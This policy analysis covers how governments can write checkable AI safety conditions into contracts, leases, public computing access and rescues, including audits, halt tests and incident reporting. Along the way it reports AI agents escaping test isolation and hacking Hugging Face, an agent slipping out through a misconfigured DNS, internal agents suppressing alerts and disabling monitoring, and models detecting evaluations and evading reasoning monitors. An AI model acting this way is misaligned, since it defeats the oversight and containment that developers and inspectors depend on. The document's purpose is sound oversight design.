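The defence contract itself gave the government little leverage, since it was worth at most about $100 million a year, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic told Lin's court that the wider measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars by driving away other customers. The potential loss was so large because the government could affect Anthropic's business with companies that wanted defence contracts of their own.

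The department also had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. A safeguard that depends on one company's refusal lasts only as long as that company can keep refusing, and it does not bind the competitor that takes over the work. If Congress wanted to keep AI out of lethal decisions or domestic surveillance, it could prohibit those uses by law. "All lawful uses" would then exclude them whichever company supplied the model.

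A small grant gives the government little leverage over a frontier AI developer, so those writing safety conditions may want to add stronger penalties, such as exclusion from all federal business. A later administration could use the same penalties to make the developer remove its safeguards. The law that creates the penalties should therefore specify which breaches they apply to, require notice and a hearing, and prohibit officials from using them against a company that refuses to weaken a safety measure.

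## Writing AI safety requirements that an outsider can check

A law can reserve harsh penalties for specified breaches only if officials can tell when one has happened. A duty to "make the model safe" is no easier for them to check than AstraZeneca's promise of best reasonable efforts was for the EU. It helps to ask what an inspector would look at: an event, access to a model, a control that either works or doesn't, a process that leaves records, or an outcome.

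| Kind | Weak clause | Stronger clause |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "The company will promptly report serious incidents." | "The company will notify the inspector within 72 hours of the first sign that a model has gone beyond its permissions, whether or not it did any harm." |
| Access | "The company will cooperate with government testing." | "The company will give the named tester each covered model, with and without its safeguards, 30 days before anyone outside the company can use it." |
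| Control | "The company will keep its models secure and be able to stop them." | "The inspector may order a halt at any time and measure how long it takes, and may hire a team to try to copy a decoy file stored with the weights." |
| Process | "The company will follow industry best practice." | "Each year an auditor chosen by the funder will compare the company's records with its published safety framework and publish any departures." |
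| Outcome | "The company's models will be safe." | "The company will not release a model that completes more than a set share of the tester's unpublished attack tasks." |

Events and access are the easiest to check because they have dates. Controls need a live test. Processes leave documents, though these may not describe what staff did. Outcomes matter most, but no inspector can observe that a model will never cause a disaster, so a contract has to rely mostly on the other four kinds of requirement.

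### Deciding when an incident has happened

When a 72-hour deadline expires depends on when the clock starts. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls separating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An internal service that the models had misused failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security response the next day, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The company announced the intrusion on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If the 72 hours had started with the security response, they would have ended on 8 July. If they had started when staff understood that a model was responsible, OpenAI could have had much longer. The stronger clause avoids this problem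 by counting from the first sign of an incident, even if nobody can explain it yet.

The contract also has to define an incident. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. Even if the numbers are right, some of the gap may come from different views of which incidents were worth publishing. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, but an internal safety group settles disagreements. A contract could require the company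 to log every event that fits a fixed description and let the inspector read the full log.

OpenAI has suggested one such description. It supports a duty to notify the victims when a model gets around another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This would cover the Hugging Face break-in. It would probably miss an incident that September, when an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The agent harmed nobody, but the incident showed that the isolation did not work, and an inspector needs to hear about such failures before a worse one follows.

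### What developers must already do

A condition that repeats the law adds only another penalty for breaking it, so anyone drafting conditions needs to know what the law already requires of frontier developers.

The main AI safety duties in the United States come from state laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require published safety frameworks, and that the New York law sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. In Europe, the AI Act requires these companies to adopt a safety policy, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

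| Rule | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
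| EU AI Act | Adopt a policy for managing severe risks | Binding since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Give the government up to 30 days of early access to some models | Voluntary, signed in June 2026 |

A 72-hour reporting clause would therefore add little for a developer that the New York law covers, unless the clause applied to more kinds of incident than the law does. An audit clause in a contract signed now could bring the first audit forward by a year.

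Unreleased models are a larger gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, applies its risk assessments to externally deployed models. It covers internally deployed models only where they might circumvent oversight. Yet the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A contract could instead apply from the start of training.

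Some laws may also miss capable models because they define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below a fixed threshold. A contract with a named developer can avoid this problem by covering every model above a certain level of ability, or the developer's most capable models, regardless of the computing power used to train them.

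Companies have also made promises that a funder could turn into duties. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the company has suitable safeguards. In its policy, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model at the highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Fortune notes that the policy is voluntary. A company would find it awkward to refuse a contract term copied from its own website, and the funder would gain a remedy if the company later changed its mind.

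### Thirty days of access before release

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June 2026, after scrapping a version that asked for up to 90 days. Technology executives and some of his advisers had said this was too long, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework and a classified process for measuring models' skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

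The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. News reports incorrectly described the 30 days as access before public release. Under the order, the government could see a model well before the public does, but "up to 30 days" also allows a developer to offer only two.

The order also provides that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. An agency that wanted to make access a condition of public support would therefore need authority from another law, such as the one that funds the support. With that authority, it could turn the voluntary request into a duty by setting a minimum period and naming the tester. It would also have to specify what happens if the test goes badly, because under the executive order officials could find a serious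 danger on day 20 and have no power to delay the release on day 30.

Because the threshold is classified, companies can't easily train a model to score just below it, but outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently. The framework covers cyber capabilities, so a contract that addresses biological weapons or loss of control would need other tests.

### Why test results are weak evidence

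When a model is required to pass a safety test, a pass is harder to interpret than a failure. A failure shows that the model can do something dangerous. A pass may mean that the model lacked the ability, that the testers prompted it badly, or that it recognised the test and behaved better than usual. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

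An inspector can reduce this problem by using unpublished tasks, realistic settings and records of what the model did in ordinary use. But the inspector still can't be sure that a model that behaves well in a thousand tests will also behave well when it has a real opportunity to cause harm.

A score also gives the company a target. Firms in the EU's subsidy scheme sized their projects just below the threshold for clawback, and an AI developer could similarly keep a model just under a capability limit. A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how hard it is to choose a measure that resists this.

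On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. If a model gave the correct tokens in a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

and its perplexity is e to the power L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Lower is better. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would set common limits using loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI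 systems become, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports.

Perplexity is useful for this purpose because a company can calculate it early, before turning the raw model into a product, and use it to forecast how strong the model will be. It also captures improvements in training methods that a limit on computing power would miss. Publishing it put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since competitors could then see more clearly where the company stood.

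In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published the company's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. The measure covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the reinforcement learning that then teaches it to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

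Kaplan's other two objections are that companies could get around a limit on loss. A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, which would cost almost nothing. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. So the limit might lead companies to build the same capabilities in a more dangerous way.

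Companies' scores are also hard to compare because they depend on the training data and on how each company divides text into tokens, as the blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 300 on a passage. If the first divides the passage into 100 tokens, its loss is 3 per token and its perplexity is about 20. If the second uses 150 tokens, its loss is 2 per token and its perplexity is about 7, although it predicts the passage no better. A contract could make the figures comparable by measuring loss per character on a text that the inspector chooses and keeps secret, but this would not answer any of Kaplan's objections.

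Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Together these are harder to manipulate than loss alone, although an outsider would need the company's internal records to measure the research speed-up. In a contract, all these numbers are best used to trigger closer inspection. A company would have less reason to manipulate its score if crossing a threshold brought in an inspector for two weeks than if it stopped a release worth billions of dollars.

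### What an auditor can test in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity's risks are acceptably low. It starts with a claim, such as "this training run cannot harm anyone outside the company", and breaks it into smaller claims that someone can examine. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It covers technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of past incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

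OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards that such a case would rely on. The company divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and reviews the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. Some of the claims are easy to test and others are nearly impossible to test.

| Claim | What an auditor can do |
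|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet during training | Try to contact an outside server from the training environment |
| Monitoring covers all frontier models | Pick jobs at random from the computing records and look for the matching monitoring logs |
| The company can stop a model quickly | Order a halt without warning and time it |
| The model will follow its developers' intentions | Review the company's tests, which cannot settle the question |

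OpenAI's central halt system, Control Room, is a good example of a control that an outsider can check. It stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if the researchers did not build a stop function into their programs. If Control Room fails, frontier research models also stop. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which comes from stored permissions that take time to expire.

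But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, so they exclude the time staff spend deciding whether to give it. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, yet OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The contract should therefore limit the whole period from the first alert to the model's last output, and the auditor should test compliance by staging a false alarm.

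An auditor should also ask whether the safeguards are independent. OpenAI isolates research models with three layers: restricted permissions, virtual machines that separate each job from the underlying computers, and a barrier between the whole cluster and the internet. If each layer failed 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would fail together one time in a million. That figure would not hold if a single mistake could affect every layer. The agent in September got out through a misconfigured DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and OpenAI responded by adding blocks in two independent layers.

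The records may be unreliable. According to Boone, California's complaint cites an October OpenAI report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An auditor who relies on monitoring logs therefore needs a copy that the company's models cannot access.

OpenAI's approach makes the research stage the easiest to audit. The company concedes that it cannot yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself, so during research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, which an outsider can test. Once employees use the model in their work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment. The best time for a contractual check is just before employees start using the model, when an auditor can still test most of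 the safeguards and the company can still keep the model isolated.

### Who should check, and who should pay

Government institutes are the natural choice for tests that involve state secrets, such as whether a model could help to attack military networks. They need the model itself, including a version without its usual safeguards, and enough computing power to test it properly. The main American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. In May 2026 NIST announced that the center had agreed to test new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, then removed the announcement without explanation, CIO Dive reported. An institute that depends on the current administration's support may not last through a ten-year contract.

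Licensed auditors are suited to checking processes and records. They need the incident log, the monitoring records, the minutes of safety reviews and private interviews with staff, but they mostly don't need to handle the model. The profession is still new, and California's legislature passed two bills in 2026 to help create it. According to Lehane, SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require auditors to register and would set rules on their independence. A funder that cannot wait for a licensing system could write similar rules into its own contracts.

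Independent evaluators have more technical skill and need the deepest access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that began assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring in November 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure environment at OpenAI's premises, under protocols for resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. This is close to what a strong contract would require, but OpenAI set it up voluntarily. A public funder could make such an arrangement a condition of its money, choose the evaluators and prevent the company from ending their access after an unwelcome finding.

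An evaluator that depends on the recipient for its next job has a reason to be lenient, so the recipient should not hire its own inspectors. The funder could pay the inspectors directly and deduct the cost from the award. Administering TARP cost about half a percent of the money it paid out, and the same share of a $1 billion award would provide $5 million. A university group with a small allocation of computing time could not afford a thorough audit, so the funder would have to cover the cost or ask for simpler checks. For the largest developers, the funder should set aside several years of inspection fees at signing. The duty to report incidents may continue long after the last payment, and a new government may not want to pay for inspections then.

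## Attaching safety requirements to public computing power and land

In January 2025 the US government planned to write AI safety duties into leases of federal land. Six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites where private companies could build data centres capable of training frontier models. The companies would pay all the costs, including a market rent, so the government was mainly offering speed rather than a subsidy in the usual sense. The sites would be close to high-voltage power lines, and the government aimed to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025.

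### The lease terms of Executive Order 14141

Four of the terms that the departments were to put in the leases bear on safety or security.

| Subject | What the company had to do | What the order left open |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow technical standards for protecting the site's property, "including AI model weights" | Which standards, which Commerce Department officials had yet to identify |
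| Evaluation | Sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute on "collaborative research and evaluations" | How long testing would last and what would follow a bad result |
| Government access | Offer its models for national security work on terms at least as good as market rates, and help to assess them regularly | Which models, and how soon |
| Investment | Report who was financing the site and the models running there, and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on security grounds | How often to report |

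The AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the evaluations would "assess models for risks to safety and security" and for their usefulness to national security.

The best-drafted part is the list of models that the evaluation term covers, which are those "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". A company could not have avoided the term by training a model elsewhere and then bringing it to the federal site, or by fine-tuning someone else's model. The agreement would not have covered a model that was never at the site, which limits the term's reach but also makes it easier to defend constitutionally.

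The term was weaker on what the institute could do with its findings, because a memorandum to "facilitate" research gives an evaluator access but no power to delay a release. The order also called for penalties only in connection with security. The Defense Department had a year to write regulations on protecting computing hardware, with "appropriate penalties", and the Energy Department was to impose much the same rules on its own sites. A built-in waiver let both departments leave out any lease term they considered inconsistent with national defence, national security or the public interest.

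The evaluation term applied to companies "owning or operating" a data centre under a contract with the government, so it could have missed the many developers that rent their data centres. If a property company had built and run a data centre and rented it to a frontier developer, the property company would have signed the memorandum, and the developer, which had the models, might have owed the institute nothing.

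### What replaced it

The order never led to a lease. The departments were due to name the winning companies by 30 June 2025 but had named none by then. President Trump revoked the order on 23 July through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The Energy Department asked for data-centre proposals at Oak Ridge in Tennessee that October and at Paducah in Kentucky in November, after the revocation had removed the safety terms.

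The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) cited "pages of DEI and climate requirements" as the reason for the revocation. That was a fair description of some of the order, which had required new clean power for every hour of a data centre's operation. The explanation did not mention the order's provisions on model evaluations, which were revoked with the rest of it. Anyone who wants a safety duty to last should therefore be wary of putting it in the same document as conditions that the next government is likely to oppose.

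The new order opens federal land without requiring companies to have their models tested or to protect the weights, but it does not prohibit such terms. The Energy Department is to offer "appropriate authorizations" for its sites, and the military can lease land subject to "security and force protection considerations". Officials could still try to negotiate a clause requiring evaluations.

The Energy Department may still have leases to which it could attach a safety requirement. By late August 2026 it had turned down the Oak Ridge bids and was working to complete and sign leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth in Ohio, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. It had chosen the investment company Brookfield to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026)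 presents that project in terms of jobs and electricity prices and does not mention the models that will run there. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the department picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

The military's offers show that the government is still willing to attach demanding conditions to land. In November 2026 the Army invited proposals for 25-year leases at nine bases, with a deadline of 18 January 2027. It will reject any plan for a data centre without a power plant (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Developers must also be able to supply the base with electricity for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). An inspector can check that condition by disconnecting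 the base from the grid. Meeting it probably costs far more than giving an outside tester a month with a model, so if the Army gets good bids, the cost of testing alone is unlikely to put developers off. They might object more to the delay and the loss of control.

At two other bases, Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, the Army wants to be paid in computing capacity instead of rent. In March 2026 it chose the investment firm Carlyle and the data-centre company CyrusOne for exclusive negotiations, with about $2 billion of investment expected at each site, according to 李's *以土地换算力*, a Chinese report that draws on the *Financial Times*. A safety funder could adapt this arrangement by using a lease to reserve some of the tenant's machines for evaluators, who need a lot of computing power to test a large model.

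### The tenant behind the tenant

The companies negotiating for these sites are investors, builders and contractors, and frontier developers will be their customers. At Portsmouth, SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, plans a 10-gigawatt campus, and OpenAI has agreed to take about 8 gigawatts of it. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centres and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). A federal lease that imposed safety duties only on SB Energy would therefore not bind OpenAI, which develops the models. The government would have to make SB Energy include those duties in its own lease to OpenAI or, preferably, get OpenAI to sign an agreement directly with the government, since SB Energy would probably be reluctant to discipline a customer that leases most of its campus.

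OpenAI might not build on federal land. SB Energy's permit applications identify a little over 1,000 acres of private land near the site for several data centres, and it has secured options to buy that land. Forster gives no reason for the choice, but the federal site, a former uranium enrichment plant, is still being cleaned up, which may be the reason. A company that can build on nearby private land can avoid any condition that applies only to the federal site. To prevent this, the government could apply the safety duties to the whole campus and make them a condition of everything it provides there, such as grid connections and permits.

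Draft terms that Pike County (2026) published for comment on 18 November include a definition of the company that would, almost unchanged, close the gap in Executive Order 14141. The definition includes the company's affiliates, tenants, operators and successors, and the terms cover land "at and around" the federal site. The terms concern money rather than safety. Each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In return, the company would pay about $5.4 million a year for each operating building, plus $120 million in fixed instalments that it would owe whether or not any building was running. With all 17 planned buildings, the payments would total $1.5 billion.

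### Access to public machines

Governments also own computers that they share with outside users. They generally choose users based on who is applying and what they want to study, and safety is mostly a research subject or a general aim.

The National Science Foundation leads the US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives American researchers and teachers time on public computers and on computing capacity that companies donate. Its first call for projects focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so it supported safety research rather than requiring every user to meet a safety standard.

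CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, has not been built yet. SB 53, the state's AI safety law, set up a consortium to design a cluster that advances AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but this wording does not require users to do anything in particular. The consortium has to report by 1 January 2027, and the cluster depends on the legislature funding it. Because the terms of access will be set later, California could include testing duties from the start, which is much easier than adding them once users are used to free computing time without them.

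Britain's AI Research Resource serves researchers and start-ups, and includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, the country's most powerful computer. When the government announced the programme in 2023, it promised its own AI safety institute priority access. Supporting safety testers in this way may be the most useful contribution public computing power can make to safety while the machines are too small for the largest developers.

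The EU's AI factories give start-ups and small companies free computing time on European supercomputers. Companies apply through one of three routes, depending on whether their project needs up to 5,000 chip-hours, up to 50,000, or more. The routes exist to match applicants with machines, but they would also be a convenient basis for safety duties that grow with the size of the project. The planned gigafactories would be far larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Private investors would pay most of the cost, so a public funder would have to negotiate the access terms with them.

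The next table estimates how long each machine would need for training runs of 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The first is the size at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the second is the threshold in SB 53. The estimates assume that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and that one user has the whole machine. For the Ohio campus, they also assume that each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

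| Machine | Chips | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 53 days | About a year and a half |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| A planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 | 3 days | 1 month |
| First 800 megawatts in Ohio, due in 2028 | About 400,000 | Less than a day | 1 week |

The real gap is wider, because the newer data centres will have faster chips and hundreds of projects share a public machine. The first phase in Ohio is also only a tenth of what OpenAI plans to lease there. Conditions on today's public machines can therefore reach universities and start-ups, including some that fine-tune powerful models released by others. A gigafactory could attract a second-tier developer. A government has to use land, power and permits to reach the companies at the frontier.

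### When cheaper computing makes a race more dangerous

Before attaching conditions, a funder should ask what cheap computing power does to safety without them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this with a model of developers racing to build a risky technology. Each developer buys computing power at price r and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). The results are

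p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β how quickly each improves with more computing power. The crucial parameter is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. It can be negative if better systems are easier to make safe.

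A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and σ is the probability that none does. Each developer then tries to maximise

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

where the prize is worth 1 and d is what a disaster would cost the developer. Spending on performance improves its chance of the prize. Spending on safety makes it likelier that there will be a prize to win, but its rivals get much of that benefit.

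If the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes a safe outcome more likely only when θ is greater than α/β. When θ is below that threshold, cheaper computing power is safer. Suppose a price cut leads a developer to double its spending on both safety and performance. Safety, expressed as odds, is then multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. With θ = 0.5, odds of 9 rise to 10.7, and the chance of a safe outcome rises from 90% to 91.5%. With θ = 2, the added risk from higher performance outweighs the benefit of the extra safety work, and the chance falls to 86.4%. In the full model, developers also change how they split their spending, but the threshold is the same.

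A subsidy to one developer can lower or raise the probability of disaster, depending partly on its size. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes that probability as low as one likes, because the other developers can no longer compete and the recipient can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely unless θ is low, because the recipient uses part of its cheaper computing power to improve performance, which makes safety harder to achieve. The result for a very large subsidy assumes that the prize is fixed. If a developer gains from better performance even without rivals, such a subsidy no longer guarantees safety.

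Jensen and colleagues then ask whom to subsidise when only a moderate sum is available. If θ is fairly high, which they think is probably the more realistic case, subsidising the more productive developer is better than subsidising its weaker rival, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. If θ is higher still, it is best to subsidise nobody. If θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker developer is safer.

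Giving the money to the most careful developer works reliably only under narrow conditions. The winning developer must be the only one who can cause a disaster, and the recipient must think safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. If their views differ only modestly, the subsidy can backfire because the careless rival falls behind and cuts corners to catch up, adding more risk than the careful developer can offset.

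These results come from a computer search over many parameter values, not from mathematical proofs. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. The developers in the model choose once, with full knowledge of each other, and cannot leave the race. I would not use the model to set a subsidy, but it is a good argument against assuming that public computing power is harmless.

The model leaves out conditions, but the paper suggests later work on contracts that trade cheap computing power for a set level of safety. The model's equations give a rough idea of what such a contract would cost. To hold s constant while performance doubles, a developer must multiply its safety spending by 2^(θ/α), which is a factor of four when α = 0.5 and θ = 1. The condition would therefore become more expensive with each generation of AI models, and developers would be more tempted to leave the contract. Rivals outside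 the contract could also respond by cutting corners on safety, which is a reason to offer the same terms to all the leading developers.

### The AI Now proposals and the risk of driving users away

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has published one of the most detailed sets of conditions for federal support to data centres. *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* covers electricity, wages, executive pay and much else. It does not cover the safety of models, but its enforcement rules would suit a safety contract.

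Clawback would be automatic and in proportion to the breach. After repeated breaches, the company would lose its support, repay it with interest and become ineligible for more. Automatic clawback would prevent officials from quietly letting a breach pass, but it would also punish honest mistakes, so a safety contract would need to allow a short period to correct them.

The institute would check a company's claims against records rather than accept its word as proof of compliance. It would compare claims about jobs with the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance, and claims about electricity costs with audited bills. For a training run, the equivalent would be the operator's records of which chips ran which job and for how long, because the developer does not control those records.

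Limits and penalties would apply to the parent company together with all its subsidiaries, joint ventures and special purpose vehicles, which are companies created to hold a single project. Otherwise a developer could split one large run among three affiliates to keep each below a threshold.

The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* offers conditions only as a fallback if a ban on building there proves impossible. The institute wants Congress to repeal the subsidies first. Its conditions would cap executives' pay at $5 million, rule out gas and nuclear power, and require the data centres to be publicly owned and serve public research. The usual objection that heavy terms will send users to private clouds has some force here, but the institute would not regard refusals as a failure.

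A government that wants developers to accept safety tests has to take the objection more seriously. It can answer it by attaching the conditions to more kinds of support, as the institute does by including tax breaks and faster permits. A developer can find another cloud provider fairly easily but would find it harder to give up a large tax deduction. The government can also keep the terms light for users who pose little risk.

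### A model access agreement

An agreement for a public machine could do this by sorting training runs into the three tiers below. The lower threshold is close to the point where the EU's largest access route begins, which is 50,000 chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^22 operations. The upper threshold comes from the AI Act.

| Size of run | Before it starts | While it runs | Before the weights leave |
|---|---|---|---|
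| Below 10^23 operations | Name the project and everyone with access | Report incidents within 72 hours | No further duty |
| 10^23 to 10^25 | Agree a test plan and meet a named security standard | Let the inspector read the job records | Give the named tester 14 days with the model |
| Above 10^25 | Submit a safety case and have an outside reviewer accept it | Give the tester intermediate versions and allow unannounced halts | Give the tester 30 days, with and without safeguards, and meet the agreed limits |

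Most university projects would fall in the first tier and need to do little more than fill in a form. In the second tier, the operator would pay for testing, since a start-up might otherwise go elsewhere to avoid the fee.

The counting rules matter as much as the thresholds. The agreement should combine runs by related companies and include computing power the user put into the same model elsewhere. It should also count the original training of any existing model that a user brings in to modify. Without that rule, somebody could take a powerful open model, use a few hundred chip-hours to remove its safeguards, and remain in the lowest tier. The tester should also be able to move a model up a tier based on its capabilities.

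The main remedy would be to suspend computing time in steps. If a report is late, the operator pauses the job and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the partly trained model). If the user does not correct the problem within ten days, the operator suspends the project. After a serious or repeated breach, it closes the accounts of the user and its affiliates. Each step takes effect without a lawsuit, and only the last is hard to reverse.

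Unlike the threat to withhold a grant, the threat to cut off computing power becomes stronger over time. A user who is 90% of the way through training could lose a nearly finished model, unless they have a copy of it. Users need backups in case the machine fails, so the operator could let them store encrypted copies elsewhere while it keeps the key until the tests are complete.

The operator's power over users' work needs limits. The user should continue to own the weights, and an independent reviewer should hear any appeal within days and restore the lost computing time if the operator was wrong. Given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the agreement should also bar the operator from suspending a user for keeping a safeguard in place.

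On leased public land, the government does not run the machines, so the developer, the data centre's owner and the government would all have to sign the agreement. It would require the owner to stop supplying chips for a particular training run if the inspector ordered it, while the developer's existing services continued. Lenders could accept this more readily than the threat of eviction because the rent would still be paid, and the government would be more likely to use this power than to evict.

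## Attaching safety requirements to a rescue of an AI company: a worked example

Land, power and computing time give a government some leverage over a frontier developer. A developer that had run out of private money would need the government far more, and might agree to safety duties it would reject today. No government has rescued a frontier developer, so the terms have to be tested on an invented company. The American argument over whether the government should rescue one began with a remark by OpenAI's finance chief.

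### From a "backstop" to public shares

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the US government should guarantee the debt that pays for AI chips. Under a guarantee, the government repays the lenders if the borrower cannot. KTVZ quotes her as saying that a "backstop" would make the financing cheaper and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's value that a company can borrow. If a guarantee raised the share of a $10 billion data centre that lenders would cover from 60% to 80%, the company would have to find $2 billion itself instead of $4 billion, and the public would carry the risk on the loan.

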